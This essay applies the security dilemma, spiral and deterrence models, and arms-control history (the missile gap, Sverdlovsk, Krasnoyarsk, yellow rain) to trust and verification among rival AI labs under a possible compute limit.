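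Exact cooperation rates do not carry over reliably from one university to another. Arechar and colleagues report that a nearly exact replication at Caltech gave results similar to those of the 2012 experiment. But in their own sessions at Nottingham, people playing the 4-point game without messages cooperated in 33 percent of moves, compared with 49 percent at Harvard. The number of rounds in each game also differed, which may explain part of the gap. The finding that people become more lenient when they know errors occur is better supported, since it appeared with different payoffs and kinds of noise.

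Companies with more at stake have sometimes shared information to reduce uncertainty, rather than relying on leniency alone. Aoyagi and colleagues cite studies of price-fixing cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins. Members of these cartels went to great lengths to share their sales figures with one another, and they sold goods among themselves to transfer profits.

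## The security dilemma: misreading motives as well as moves

Participants in these experiments knew what a partner could gain by defecting, but governments and companies have to guess what a rival wants. A state that doubles its army may fear an invasion or be planning one. Similarly, a lab that buys more chips than it seems to need may fear falling behind or hope to dominate the field. A wrong guess about motives can do more lasting damage than a wrong guess about one move, because it affects how a party interprets everything the rival does afterwards.

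### How one side's safety threatens the other

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for the predicament of groups with no common authority to protect them. Each group gathers power to be safe from the others, which gives the others more to fear. A year later the historian Herbert Butterfield described the psychology behind it. People feel their own fear vividly but cannot feel the other side's fear of them. Since they know they mean no harm, they see no innocent reason for the other side to arm.

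Jervis contrasts this with domestic life, where people can bar their windows or move to a safer street without alarming anyone but criminals. States have fewer harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's colonies. Before the First World War, the British saw Germany's growing fleet as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but they often overlooked how easily their own navy could seize German colonies and trade.

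In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. These two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell them apart** | States that want only security have to behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists, but states can often be secure at the same time. Most of history fits here. |
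| **Observers can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but it gives warning. | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

Jervis separates two aspects of the offensive advantage. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If 50 cents is enough, an $8 billion build-up leads to a $4 billion response, then a $2 billion one, and the race eventually ends. If it takes $1.50, the responses grow to $12 billion and then $18 billion. The second is whether striking first brings a large advantage. If it does, even a state that doesn't want war may attack in a crisis rather than wait.

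### Compute as offence and defence

Rival AI developers have no territory to seize, so offence would mean gaining a lead large enough to coerce rivals or shut them out for good, and defence would mean staying close enough to prevent this. Defence has the cost advantage if a lab can catch up for less than the leader spent, for instance by copying published methods. Offence has the timing advantage if an early start brings a lead that nobody can close, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it does.

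Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the facts. In 1914, Europe's leaders thought that whoever moved first would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that the decade before the war would have belonged to the safest of the four worlds if governments had understood the weapons they already had. Labs that wrongly believe in a decisive first-mover advantage would likewise race for it.

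On the other variable, compute belongs in the top row of the table. Jervis notes that a new railway near a border alarms a neighbour more if it has no commercial value, because then it can only be for war. Chips nearly always have commercial value. A data centre can serve customers one month and train a forbidden model the next, so a rival can learn little about motive from its construction. The rival also loses the warning it would get if training above the limit required special equipment. Hardware that could serve customers but could not train frontier models would ease both problems.

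The amount of compute a lab has may be better evidence of its motives than the type. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could now successfully attack Germany, and asked what the additional weapons were for. Chamberlain's suspicion was justified, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. A lab with twice the chips its customers seem to need might be planning a secret training run, expecting demand to grow, or guarding against a rival that has just built up its own supply.

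### The spiral model and the deterrence model

If a lab concludes that its rival has broken a limit, it can punish the rival or try to reassure it. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* set out two accounts of how such choices go wrong. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares the premises of the two accounts.

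| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| **The mistaken policy** | Punishment | Concessions |
| **What its makers expect** | Better behaviour | Better behaviour |
| **How the rival reacts** | Anger or fear makes it more aggressive | It sees weakness and demands more |
| **How the conflict grows** | The punisher decides that it was too mild and punishes harder | The conceding side finally stands firm, but the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far |
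| **Prescription** | Conciliate | Threaten punishment and don't yield |

The two models imply opposite responses to an apparent breach. Suppose a rival makes a purchase that looks like a breach, and a lab responds by offering it a more generous training limit. If the rival acted out of fear of falling behind, the offer may calm it. If it wants to dominate the field, it learns that breaches win concessions. Retaliation would deter the ambitious rival but confirm the frightened one's fears. Either motive could lead to exactly the same purchase, so the lab may be unable to tell from the purchase which response is right.

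According to the handout, threats are safest against a rival that knows it is the aggressor, because it is only testing whether others have noticed its aggression. Conciliation may be safer with aggressors that sincerely believe they are the injured party. Concessions are more dangerous when the rival is strong, when its demands are illegitimate, or when it can use what it gains to take more. The last condition should worry labs, since extra compute can help a rival build models that speed up its research.

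Better reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal which model applies. In the 1960s, some scholars blamed the Cold War on a spiral, while others wanted firmer deterrence. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) traced their disagreement to different beliefs about Soviet intentions rather than to different values or methods. Jervis also criticised the spiral theorists for offering little or no evidence that the Soviet Union was content with the status quo. He argues that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, and Chamberlain, who was wrong, both fitted ambiguous news into what they already believed.

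Current advice on AI depends on the same question about motives. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) reports analysts' warnings about the race between the two countries. Overcoming distrust is the right aim if each government mainly fears the other, but it would be dangerous for either government if the other intends to use a lead for coercion.

### From a misread move to a misjudged character

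The feuds between tit-for-tat players did not involve motives, and one lucky misreading could interrupt them. In a spiral, each apparent defection also lowers a party's opinion of its rival's character, and that opinion persists after the move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, credit this view to Jervis and to the political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose 1997 article *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* analysed it as a game. In such a game, states that want only security will not arm if they trust each other enough, while greedy states arm regardless. States that want only security also arm when they are frightened, so arming is evidence of greed but not proof.

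Suppose lab A is 85 percent sure that lab B wants only security and will hold back. B then buys chips, and A considers the purchase twice as likely from a greedy rival as from a security seeker. By Bayes' rule, A's confidence falls to 74 percent, just below the 75 percent required in the stag hunt described earlier, so A starts training above the limit to protect itself. B sees this real breach and starts training above the limit too.

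How A interprets this response depends on how A thinks B sees A. If A assumes that B knows A is peaceful, it sees no innocent reason for B to respond. If A then judges the response five times as likely from a greedy rival as from a security seeker, its confidence that B is a security seeker drops to 36 percent. If A realises that a frightened security seeker would have done the same, it learns nothing about B's motives from the response, and its confidence stays at 74 percent. A little reassurance would then restore cooperation, whereas at 36 percent A would need evidence more than five times as likely from a security seeker as from a greedy rival.

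The MIT handout describes a common bias in three steps. Policymakers underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is. They believe that circumstances, especially the other side's behaviour, forced them into it. They then assume that the other side knows this, so they mistake a provoked response for unprovoked malice. When the American Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it must have a guilty conscience.

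AI companies also say they are forced to race. Anthropic's stated reason for not pausing alone was that a pause would only change who leads the field. That may well be true, but a rival could give the same reason, and each company might still see the other's racing as a choice.

The bias can also shape which options decision-makers consider. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither would build.

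Once a party has formed a low opinion of its rival, it needs stronger evidence to change its mind. Jervis cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with reversed colours than ordinary ones, and sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards. He thinks it can be reasonable to interpret new evidence in the light of old beliefs, since a government with good reason to think a rival aggressive should be suspicious of its offers. But he thinks decision-makers more often err by holding on to a view too long than by giving it up too quickly. A lab that has decided its rival is greedy may see an offer of inspections as a trick, even though it would have welcomed the same offer a year earlier.

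### Arms races that start from small doubts

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that a race can begin even if nobody has misread a signal. In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows only its own inclination to arm. Almost all players would prefer that neither side arm, but a few would arm whatever the other did. Under some conditions, those few make an arms race certain.

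A numerical example shows how the fear spreads. Suppose each lab has a private cost of racing, anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability. A lab gains 0.5 by racing against a rival that holds back, and loses 11 by holding back against a rival that races. The 5 percent of labs with a cost below 0.5 race regardless, so any lab faces at least a 5 percent chance that its rival will race. That risk makes racing worthwhile for every lab with a cost below about 1.03, which raises the share that race to 10 percent. Knowing this, labs with slightly higher costs also decide to race. The share rises to 16 percent, then 22 percent, and continues to 100 percent.

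If the loss from holding back against a racer were 5.5 instead of 11, the process would stop at 10 percent with the same number of greedy labs. As in the stag hunt, reducing the loss from being cheated could therefore prevent some races, even if labs learned nothing more about each other's motives.

Baliga and Sjöström also found that non-binding messages can help prevent an arms race. If players who would always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the two sides exchange such messages first and the chance of a race is close to zero.

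### Why a spiral can end

Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer an explanation of why spirals end that doesn't require anyone to become kinder. In their model, two groups take turns to act. Each turn falls to a new representative, who sees only whether the other group's last action looked peaceful or aggressive. With a small probability μ₀, the other group is hostile and always acts aggressively. Normal groups play something like a stag hunt. A peaceful action looks aggressive with probability π, but an aggressive one never looks peaceful.

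Suppose a normal representative sees aggression in round *t*. A hostile group would certainly have caused it. A normal group would have caused it only if at least one of the *t* actions so far had looked aggressive by mistake, because each normal representative who sees aggression passes it on. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − (1 − π)ᵗ, so the probability that the other group is hostile is

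μₜ = μ₀ / {μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)[1 − (1 − π)ᵗ]}.

The table uses a 10 percent initial chance of hostility, a 5 percent error rate and the stag hunt payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. With these numbers, a representative should risk a peaceful action if the chance of hostility is below about 21.1 percent.

| Round | Chance that a normal group would look aggressive by now | Chance that a group that looks aggressive is hostile |
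|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69% |
| 2 | 10% | 53% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 21.7% |
| 11 | 43% | 20.5% |

In round 1, aggression is 20 times as likely from a hostile group as from a normal one. By round 11 it is only 2.3 times as likely, because so many normal groups would also be retaliating by then. If the spiral continued indefinitely, the ratio would approach 1, and aggression would no longer help distinguish hostile groups from normal ones. The chance of hostility would return to the original 10 percent, which was low enough to make cooperation worth trying in the first place. In this example, the representative in round 11 tries a peaceful action even after just seeing aggression. Cooperation usually resumes if the other group is normal, while a hostile group rebuffs the attempt, and the count starts again in either case.

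Reducing errors helps only modestly. With a 5 percent error rate, two normal groups appear aggressive to each other in 26 percent of rounds. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent lowers this share to 19 percent, and it approaches 18 percent as errors become even rarer. Rarer errors start fewer spirals, but each spiral lasts longer because an apparent attack is more convincing evidence of aggression. At a 1 percent error rate, a new trial comes only every 43 rounds. If the initial suspicion were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the share would approach 1.5 percent as errors became rarer. Better monitoring of chip purchases would therefore leave much of the problem in place if labs remained suspicious of each other's motives.

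The result relies on short memories. If a group learned that the conflict began when the other side misread its action, it would know that the retaliation was not evidence of hostility and would try cooperation at once. Labs keep records of their own purchases, so a lab may sometimes discover that a rival turned hostile just after a purchase. But if the rival's signals are private, the lab may never learn what the rival thought it saw. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that fresh trials of cooperation still occur when representatives remember any fixed number of past signals, though no longer at regular intervals. They contrast this with a model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti in which information keeps accumulating and relations eventually settle into permanent war or permanent peace.

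Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention Colombia as a possible historical case. A civil war between Liberals and Conservatives broke out there in 1948, and some of the most hard-line leaders led the way to the power-sharing agreement that brought peace in 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that only serious empirical work could show whether their mechanism ends real conflicts. The mechanism's timing could also be a problem for AI. With monthly reviews, round 11 comes after almost a year, and both labs might train several models above the limit in that time.

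### Greedy rivals and conflict without mistakes

A government that knows about spirals may be too slow to recognise a rival that really is greedy. Many in Britain believed that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War. Jervis argues that this belief inclined them to treat Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances, and that the resulting policy "helped destroy Europe." Inspection cannot fully remove this danger, because even a perfect system shows only what a rival is doing now, and a peaceful rival may acquire new leaders or ambitions.

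Some conflicts between security seekers involve no misreading. Before 1914, Germany could not hold off France and Russia together, so even a peaceful German government would have needed the ability to defeat one of them quickly. That ability threatened both neighbours, whatever Germany intended. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treats tragic spirals from security competition as a separate type. Two AI labs could be in this second type of conflict if neither could feel safe without a lead over the other.

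In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed that two sides may fight even when each knows everything about the other, because winning today can bring a lasting advantage.

A simplified example shows why. Two rivals share 10 points a year equally, and each spends 1 point a year on arms, which leaves each with 4. If they fight, the conflict destroys 4 of the 10 points that year. Each has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the remaining 6 points that year and all 10 in each later year, when it no longer needs arms. The expected payoff from fighting is therefore 2 points in the first year, after arms spending, and 5 in each later year. With a discount factor of 0.5, peace is worth 8 points and fighting 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth 40 and fighting 47.

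Patience therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain here, the reverse of its effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If AI developers expect one victory to settle the contest permanently, those that care most about the future may have the strongest reason to race. To avoid a race, they would have to change the payoffs, for example by making a permanent lead harder to win or keep. Clearing up misreadings would not help, because neither side is mistaken about the other.

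## Arms control cases of misread restraint and disputed breaches

In the models and experiments described so far, someone always knows who really defected, but the truth about a dispute between governments may take years to emerge. Enough is now known about several disputes from the Cold War and the 1990s to compare what one side suspected with what the other was doing.

| | The rival kept its word | The rival broke its word |
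|---|---|---|
| **Suspected at the time** | The United States, after it gave up biological weapons in 1969; Russia, after a tremor near its nuclear test site in 1997; probably the Soviet Union over "yellow rain" | The Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak |
| **Not suspected at the time** | Former Soviet bioweapons laboratories that moved to civilian work in the 1990s | The secret Soviet bioweapons programme in the years before the Sverdlovsk outbreak |

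The missile gap does not belong in the table, because the Soviet Union had not promised to limit its missiles. But American analysts overestimated how many it had, much as a lab might overestimate a rival's computing power.

### Disbelief in the American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, and no evidence has emerged that it secretly continued the programme. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two countries dropped the on-site verification in the original British draft. The Soviet Union therefore had no agreed way to check that the Americans had stopped.

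Soviet weapons scientists assumed that the United States had not really ended its biological weapons programme. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) gives the recollections of Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet programme, before defecting in 1992. His colleagues thought the Americans were just hiding the work better, and pointed to a growing army unit for biological defence at Fort Detrick, the former centre of the American programme. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) attributes their certainty to mirror-imaging, meaning that they expected the Americans to cheat because they would have done so themselves.

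American agencies made the misreading worse. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States still had a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Wellerstein doubts that Soviet intelligence would have believed a retraction.

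At the end of 1971, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme, which came to employ about 65,000 people (Smithson 2025, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*). The timing suggests that disbelief may have driven the decision, and in *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence's deception had been too clever. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false messages had no effect on the decision. The Central Committee papers he studied never mention the messages, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about 1971.

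The expansion had other causes. The programme dated from 1928, and a secret decree issued two years before Nixon's announcement had called for preparations to match the Americans. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes two men who pushed for the expansion. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which was far behind the West, and knew that leaders would pay for weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, faced officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably countered that the Americans had moved their work to companies and universities, a claim that opponents would have found hard to disprove.

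The programme's secrecy also suggests that fear was not the main motive. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, though it can surprise them in a war. Disbelief probably helped the programme's advocates make their case, but they had other reasons for wanting the programme.

Belief in an American programme also helped to keep scientists at work. Smithson reports that recruits first heard that their research was a defence against an aggressive American programme, and only those with higher clearance learned that it was offensive. Alibek came to believe that the most senior officials had known the truth all along. Leitenberg considers some of Alibek's claims unreliable, but if this one is right, the scientists sincerely believed in the American threat while the most senior officials only pretended to.

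A Soviet delegation visited four American sites in December 1991, 22 years after the renunciation. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, Alibek found a dusty waste-treatment building with an abandoned notebook dated 1973, and biologists doing transplant research in a former weapons plant. He was convinced that the Americans had stopped, but the delegation's military members were not. One colonel had the bus stopped so he could climb and inspect a water tower. According to The New York Review of Books, Alibek's superior had told him before the trip to bring back evidence of American weapons whatever he saw.

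### The missile gap

In February 1960, an American intelligence estimate projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. A review later in 1960, in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, concluded that mass production had probably begun. The analysts still expected a build-up, although they could find no troops training with the missiles and could not positively identify a launch site outside the known test range.

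Their failure to find launch sites was weak evidence that none existed while they could see so little of the country. Suppose a rival has four missile complexes and photographs cover a fifth of the places where they might be. The chance of missing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If the photographs cover nine tenths of those places, the chance falls to 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

From the summer of 1961, the Corona spy satellites provided much better coverage. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also passed on documents about the missile programme's difficulties. Weapons and Warfare reports that this material did not change the estimates at once, partly because it differed so sharply from what analysts expected. The estimates changed that September, when *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate, put the Soviet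 force at 10 to 25 launchers. The earlier projection had been at least five times too high.

### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had pledged to stop nuclear testing. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts initially told senior officials that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion. American officials questioned Russia, which denied the charge and demanded an apology.

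The suspicion had some basis, because Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments at the site that month. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* reports Russia's explanation that these were permitted subcritical tests, which stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The United States was conducting similar tests in Nevada. The tremor was unrelated to the Russian experiments, although each had seemed to confirm the other.

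An earthquake or explosion sends out fast P waves and slower S waves, so the delay between their arrivals indicates the distance to the source. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* compares the tremor's delay with those from past nuclear explosions at the site. Records from one station placed the tremor at least 80 kilometres east of the site, and records from a second placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres to the southeast. The relative strength of the two kinds of wave also matched an earthquake. A small aftershock came from the same spot several hours later, as often happens after earthquakes.

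Norwegian seismologists quickly established that the tremor had occurred at least 100 kilometres from the site, but the American government took much longer to clear Russia. Nilsen (1997) reported that by 19 September a classified Air Force study had concluded that a small earthquake was the most likely cause. A month later the government had still not publicly withdrawn its suspicion. According to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a newspaper report from that October, some officials and scientists blamed the delay on distrust of Russia and a reluctance to admit a mistake.

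The CIA published an outside panel's findings on 4 November, 80 days after the tremor. The panel concluded that the event was almost certainly not nuclear but would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association criticised this evasion for making the monitoring system look less capable than it was.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It required each side to build its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that they would be little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a report from the mid-1980s, describes a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke both conditions. It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Soviet territory. American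 officials took this as a sign that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defence.

Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, although they knew otherwise. In an internal note from December 1986, which the National Security Archive has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar's orientation contradicted the treaty. In public, the Soviet government accused the United States of its own violations, including a new radar in Greenland.

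Neither side disputed where the radar stood or which way it faced, so further observation could not end the disagreement. A group of Americans toured the site in 1987 without settling the matter, and in August 1988 a treaty review broke up over the radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the United States declared new nuclear agreements impossible until the Soviet Union tore the radar down, and considered calling it a "material breach", which would have allowed Washington to abandon the treaty. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the radar had become a matter of "face", with each side determined not to back down.

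Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce strategic weapons, which gave him a reason to give way. In September 1989 he promised to dismantle the radar without conditions, and the next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that by May 1990 the Americans had evidence that demolition was under way.

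The Americans were right that the radar was a breach but apparently misread the motive. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had built it inland for convenience and to save money. Moscow had already agreed to tear it down by then, so it had little reason to lie about the radar's purpose. A rival can break a rule to cut costs, and a government that treats every proven breach as evidence of a plan for dominance makes the kind of error that the spiral model describes.

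### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. That November, a Russian-language magazine in West Germany reported that an explosion at a military plant had caused about a thousand deaths. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies concluded that victims had inhaled spores from a military laboratory, which would suggest work that the Biological Weapons Convention forbids.

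President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who had once favoured the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat, led a team to the city to investigate. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and placed most of them in a narrow zone running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would be very unlikely to produce such a pattern.

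The original accusation was correct about the source but wrong about the details. Estimates of deaths range from 66 to 105. Alibek attributed the leak to a missing exhaust filter. Much of the decisive evidence, such as weather records and the victims' addresses, had existed since 1979, but outside investigators had to wait for access to it.

Sverdlovsk had raised suspicions, but the size of the Soviet programme became known only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in October 1989. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed Moscow to end the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it.

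Satellites were of limited use because a bioweapons plant looks much like a vaccine or dairy plant from outside. Access to the buildings can reveal more. Smithson describes how United Nations inspectors exposed Iraq's bioweapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War despite Iraq's extensive efforts to hide it. Access can also show that a laboratory's work is legitimate. Western aid programmes helped convert Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian work, and the accompanying visits gave reassurance about the new work. Three Russian military laboratories stayed closed to visitors, and American doubts about them persisted.

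### Yellow rain

In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) recounts the accusation and its lessons for arms control. Refugees had described attacks with a yellow substance falling from the sky, and an early laboratory analysis seemed to find toxins in samples. The Soviet Union denied the charge.

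The evidence weakened as more people examined it. In *Yellow Rain*, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) argued that the case had collapsed. Other laboratories could not confirm the early toxin findings, and the yellow spots turned out to be mostly pollen from the droppings of wild honeybees. The Reagan administration nevertheless repeated the charge in its 1987 report on Soviet violations. The controversy has never been fully settled, and Tucker wrote in 2002 that conflicting evidence had revived it.

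### What ended the disputes, and how long it took

| Episode | Was the suspicion correct? | What ended the dispute | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novaya Zemlya | No | Seismic records | 80 days |
| Missile gap | No | Satellite photographs and a spy's documents | 19 months after the February 1960 estimate |
| Krasnoyarsk | Yes, but not about the purpose | A Soviet admission | More than 5 years |
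| Sverdlovsk | Yes | A Russian admission and a map of the victims | 13 to 15 years |
| American renunciation | No | Visits, which convinced only some of the visitors | 22 years |
| Yellow rain | Probably not | Nothing has ended it completely | Still open after 20 years |

The two quickest disputes ended because one side could measure what it needed to without the other's permission. Independent experts could also check the seismic records and reach the same answer. In the yellow rain case, the accusers also had physical samples, but laboratories disagreed about what was in them.

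Denials were almost no help in judging whether an accusation was true. Moscow denied all four accusations it faced in these cases. Two of the denials were false, one was true and one was probably true.

Most of these delays would be too long for AI developers who fear that a rival's secret training run could decide the contest. They would have to act within the response window, the time between a secret breach and the point at which answering it no longer helps. If a forbidden run took three months and the first suspicious sign appeared two weeks after it started, even an investigation as quick as the one in 1997 would end a few days after the run did. If the parties instead accepted the technical findings as soon as experts had them, they might still have most of the run left in which to respond.

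The superpowers had time to wait because none of these breaches was likely to change the balance of power quickly. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still under construction in late 1986, years after the Americans found it. The Soviet Union's biological weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska.

The six episodes cannot show how often accusations are correct, even though they fill every cell of the table. Undiscovered violations are missing from the record, and historians write little about states that comply without arousing suspicion. Only two cases support the idea that measurement ends disputes quickly, and both are well known partly because the measurements were so decisive. The truth about Sverdlovsk and the Soviet bioweapons programme might have stayed hidden much longer if the Soviet Union had survived.

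## What rivals in AI can see of each other, and what it might mean

Satellite photographs could settle whether there was a missile gap because a missile on a launcher has few innocent explanations. AI developers mostly see each other's chips, data centres and announcements, each of which has several innocent explanations. They also have no agreed limit to compare this evidence with, although many of them called for one in 2026.

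### Pledges without a definition of a breach

More than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026, but it does not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause. The signatories' employers could start a larger training run the day after the statement without breaking any promise.

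On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details still needed work, and Berkowitz doubted that the four agreed on what "slow" meant. On 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to take steps such as admitting outside evaluators, but it set no penalties.

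Some observers thought the endorsements were insincere. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their pledges were either an attempt to get regulation that favoured them or an election-season trick. But a lab with the preferences of a stag hunt player would stop only if its rivals did. It would also fail this test, and Sacks would mistake it for a cheat.

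Berkowitz suggests a further motive, that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. A lab that intended to keep racing would also have had this reason to endorse the essay, so the endorsements are weak evidence of which labs will hold back.

### Signs that a rival might have cheated

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two labs have agreed not to train any model above a certain size. The table lists signs that each might notice in the other, with a rough judgement of each sign's likelihood ratio. A sign with a ratio close to 1 should hardly change anyone's mind.

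| Sign | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip purchase | Customer demand or safety monitoring | A forbidden training run | Close to 1 |
| Report of chip smuggling | Ordinary commercial work by a company that cannot buy chips legally | Computing power hidden for a forbidden run | Close to 1 for a rumour, higher if confirmed |
| New data centre | Expected growth | Capacity for a forbidden run | Close to 1 |
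| Unexpectedly strong model | Better methods, or training that predates the limit | Training above the limit | High only if the jump is too large for other explanations |
| Low stated training cost | Efficiency or narrow accounting | Concealment of a larger run | Close to 1 |
| False safety claim | Honest mistake | Deception | A little above 1 |
| Late safety document | Slow testing or writing | Concealment of bad results | A little above 1, higher if it keeps happening |
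| Suspected distillation | Similar training data | Copying a rival's model without permission | Low for similar answers, high for organised mass querying |

**Chips and data centres.** In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power caused by heavy use of OpenAI's Astra model. A company short of computing power needs more chips whether or not it plans a secret training run. If honest labs made a purchase of a given size in half of all quarters and cheating labs did so in 60 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2. A rival that had put the chance of cheating at 10 percent should raise it only to about 12 percent after seeing such a purchase.

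Extra chips may be a sign of caution. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded safety monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. A lab that adopted similar monitoring without cutting back its other work would have to buy more chips, and its rivals might mistake the purchase for preparation to race.

Smuggling is better evidence of a breach, though perhaps not of a forbidden run. A confirmed case shows that someone evaded American export controls, but a company barred from buying advanced chips has a reason to smuggle them even if it only wants to serve customers. The greater harm is that smuggling makes other evidence less reliable. Once a lab knows that its rival has chips the lab cannot count, finding no sign of a forbidden run is less reassuring.

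Export controls are also ambiguous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei restates a plan to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. An American reader may see two sensible precautions, but a Chinese official could reasonably see a proposal to freeze the race while the United States is ahead.

Data centres are hard to hide, but they reveal old decisions. A site that takes two years to build reflects what its owner expected two years ago, possibly before any limit existed. A cancelled site is not clear evidence of restraint either, because data centres have become unpopular and local opposition may have stopped it.

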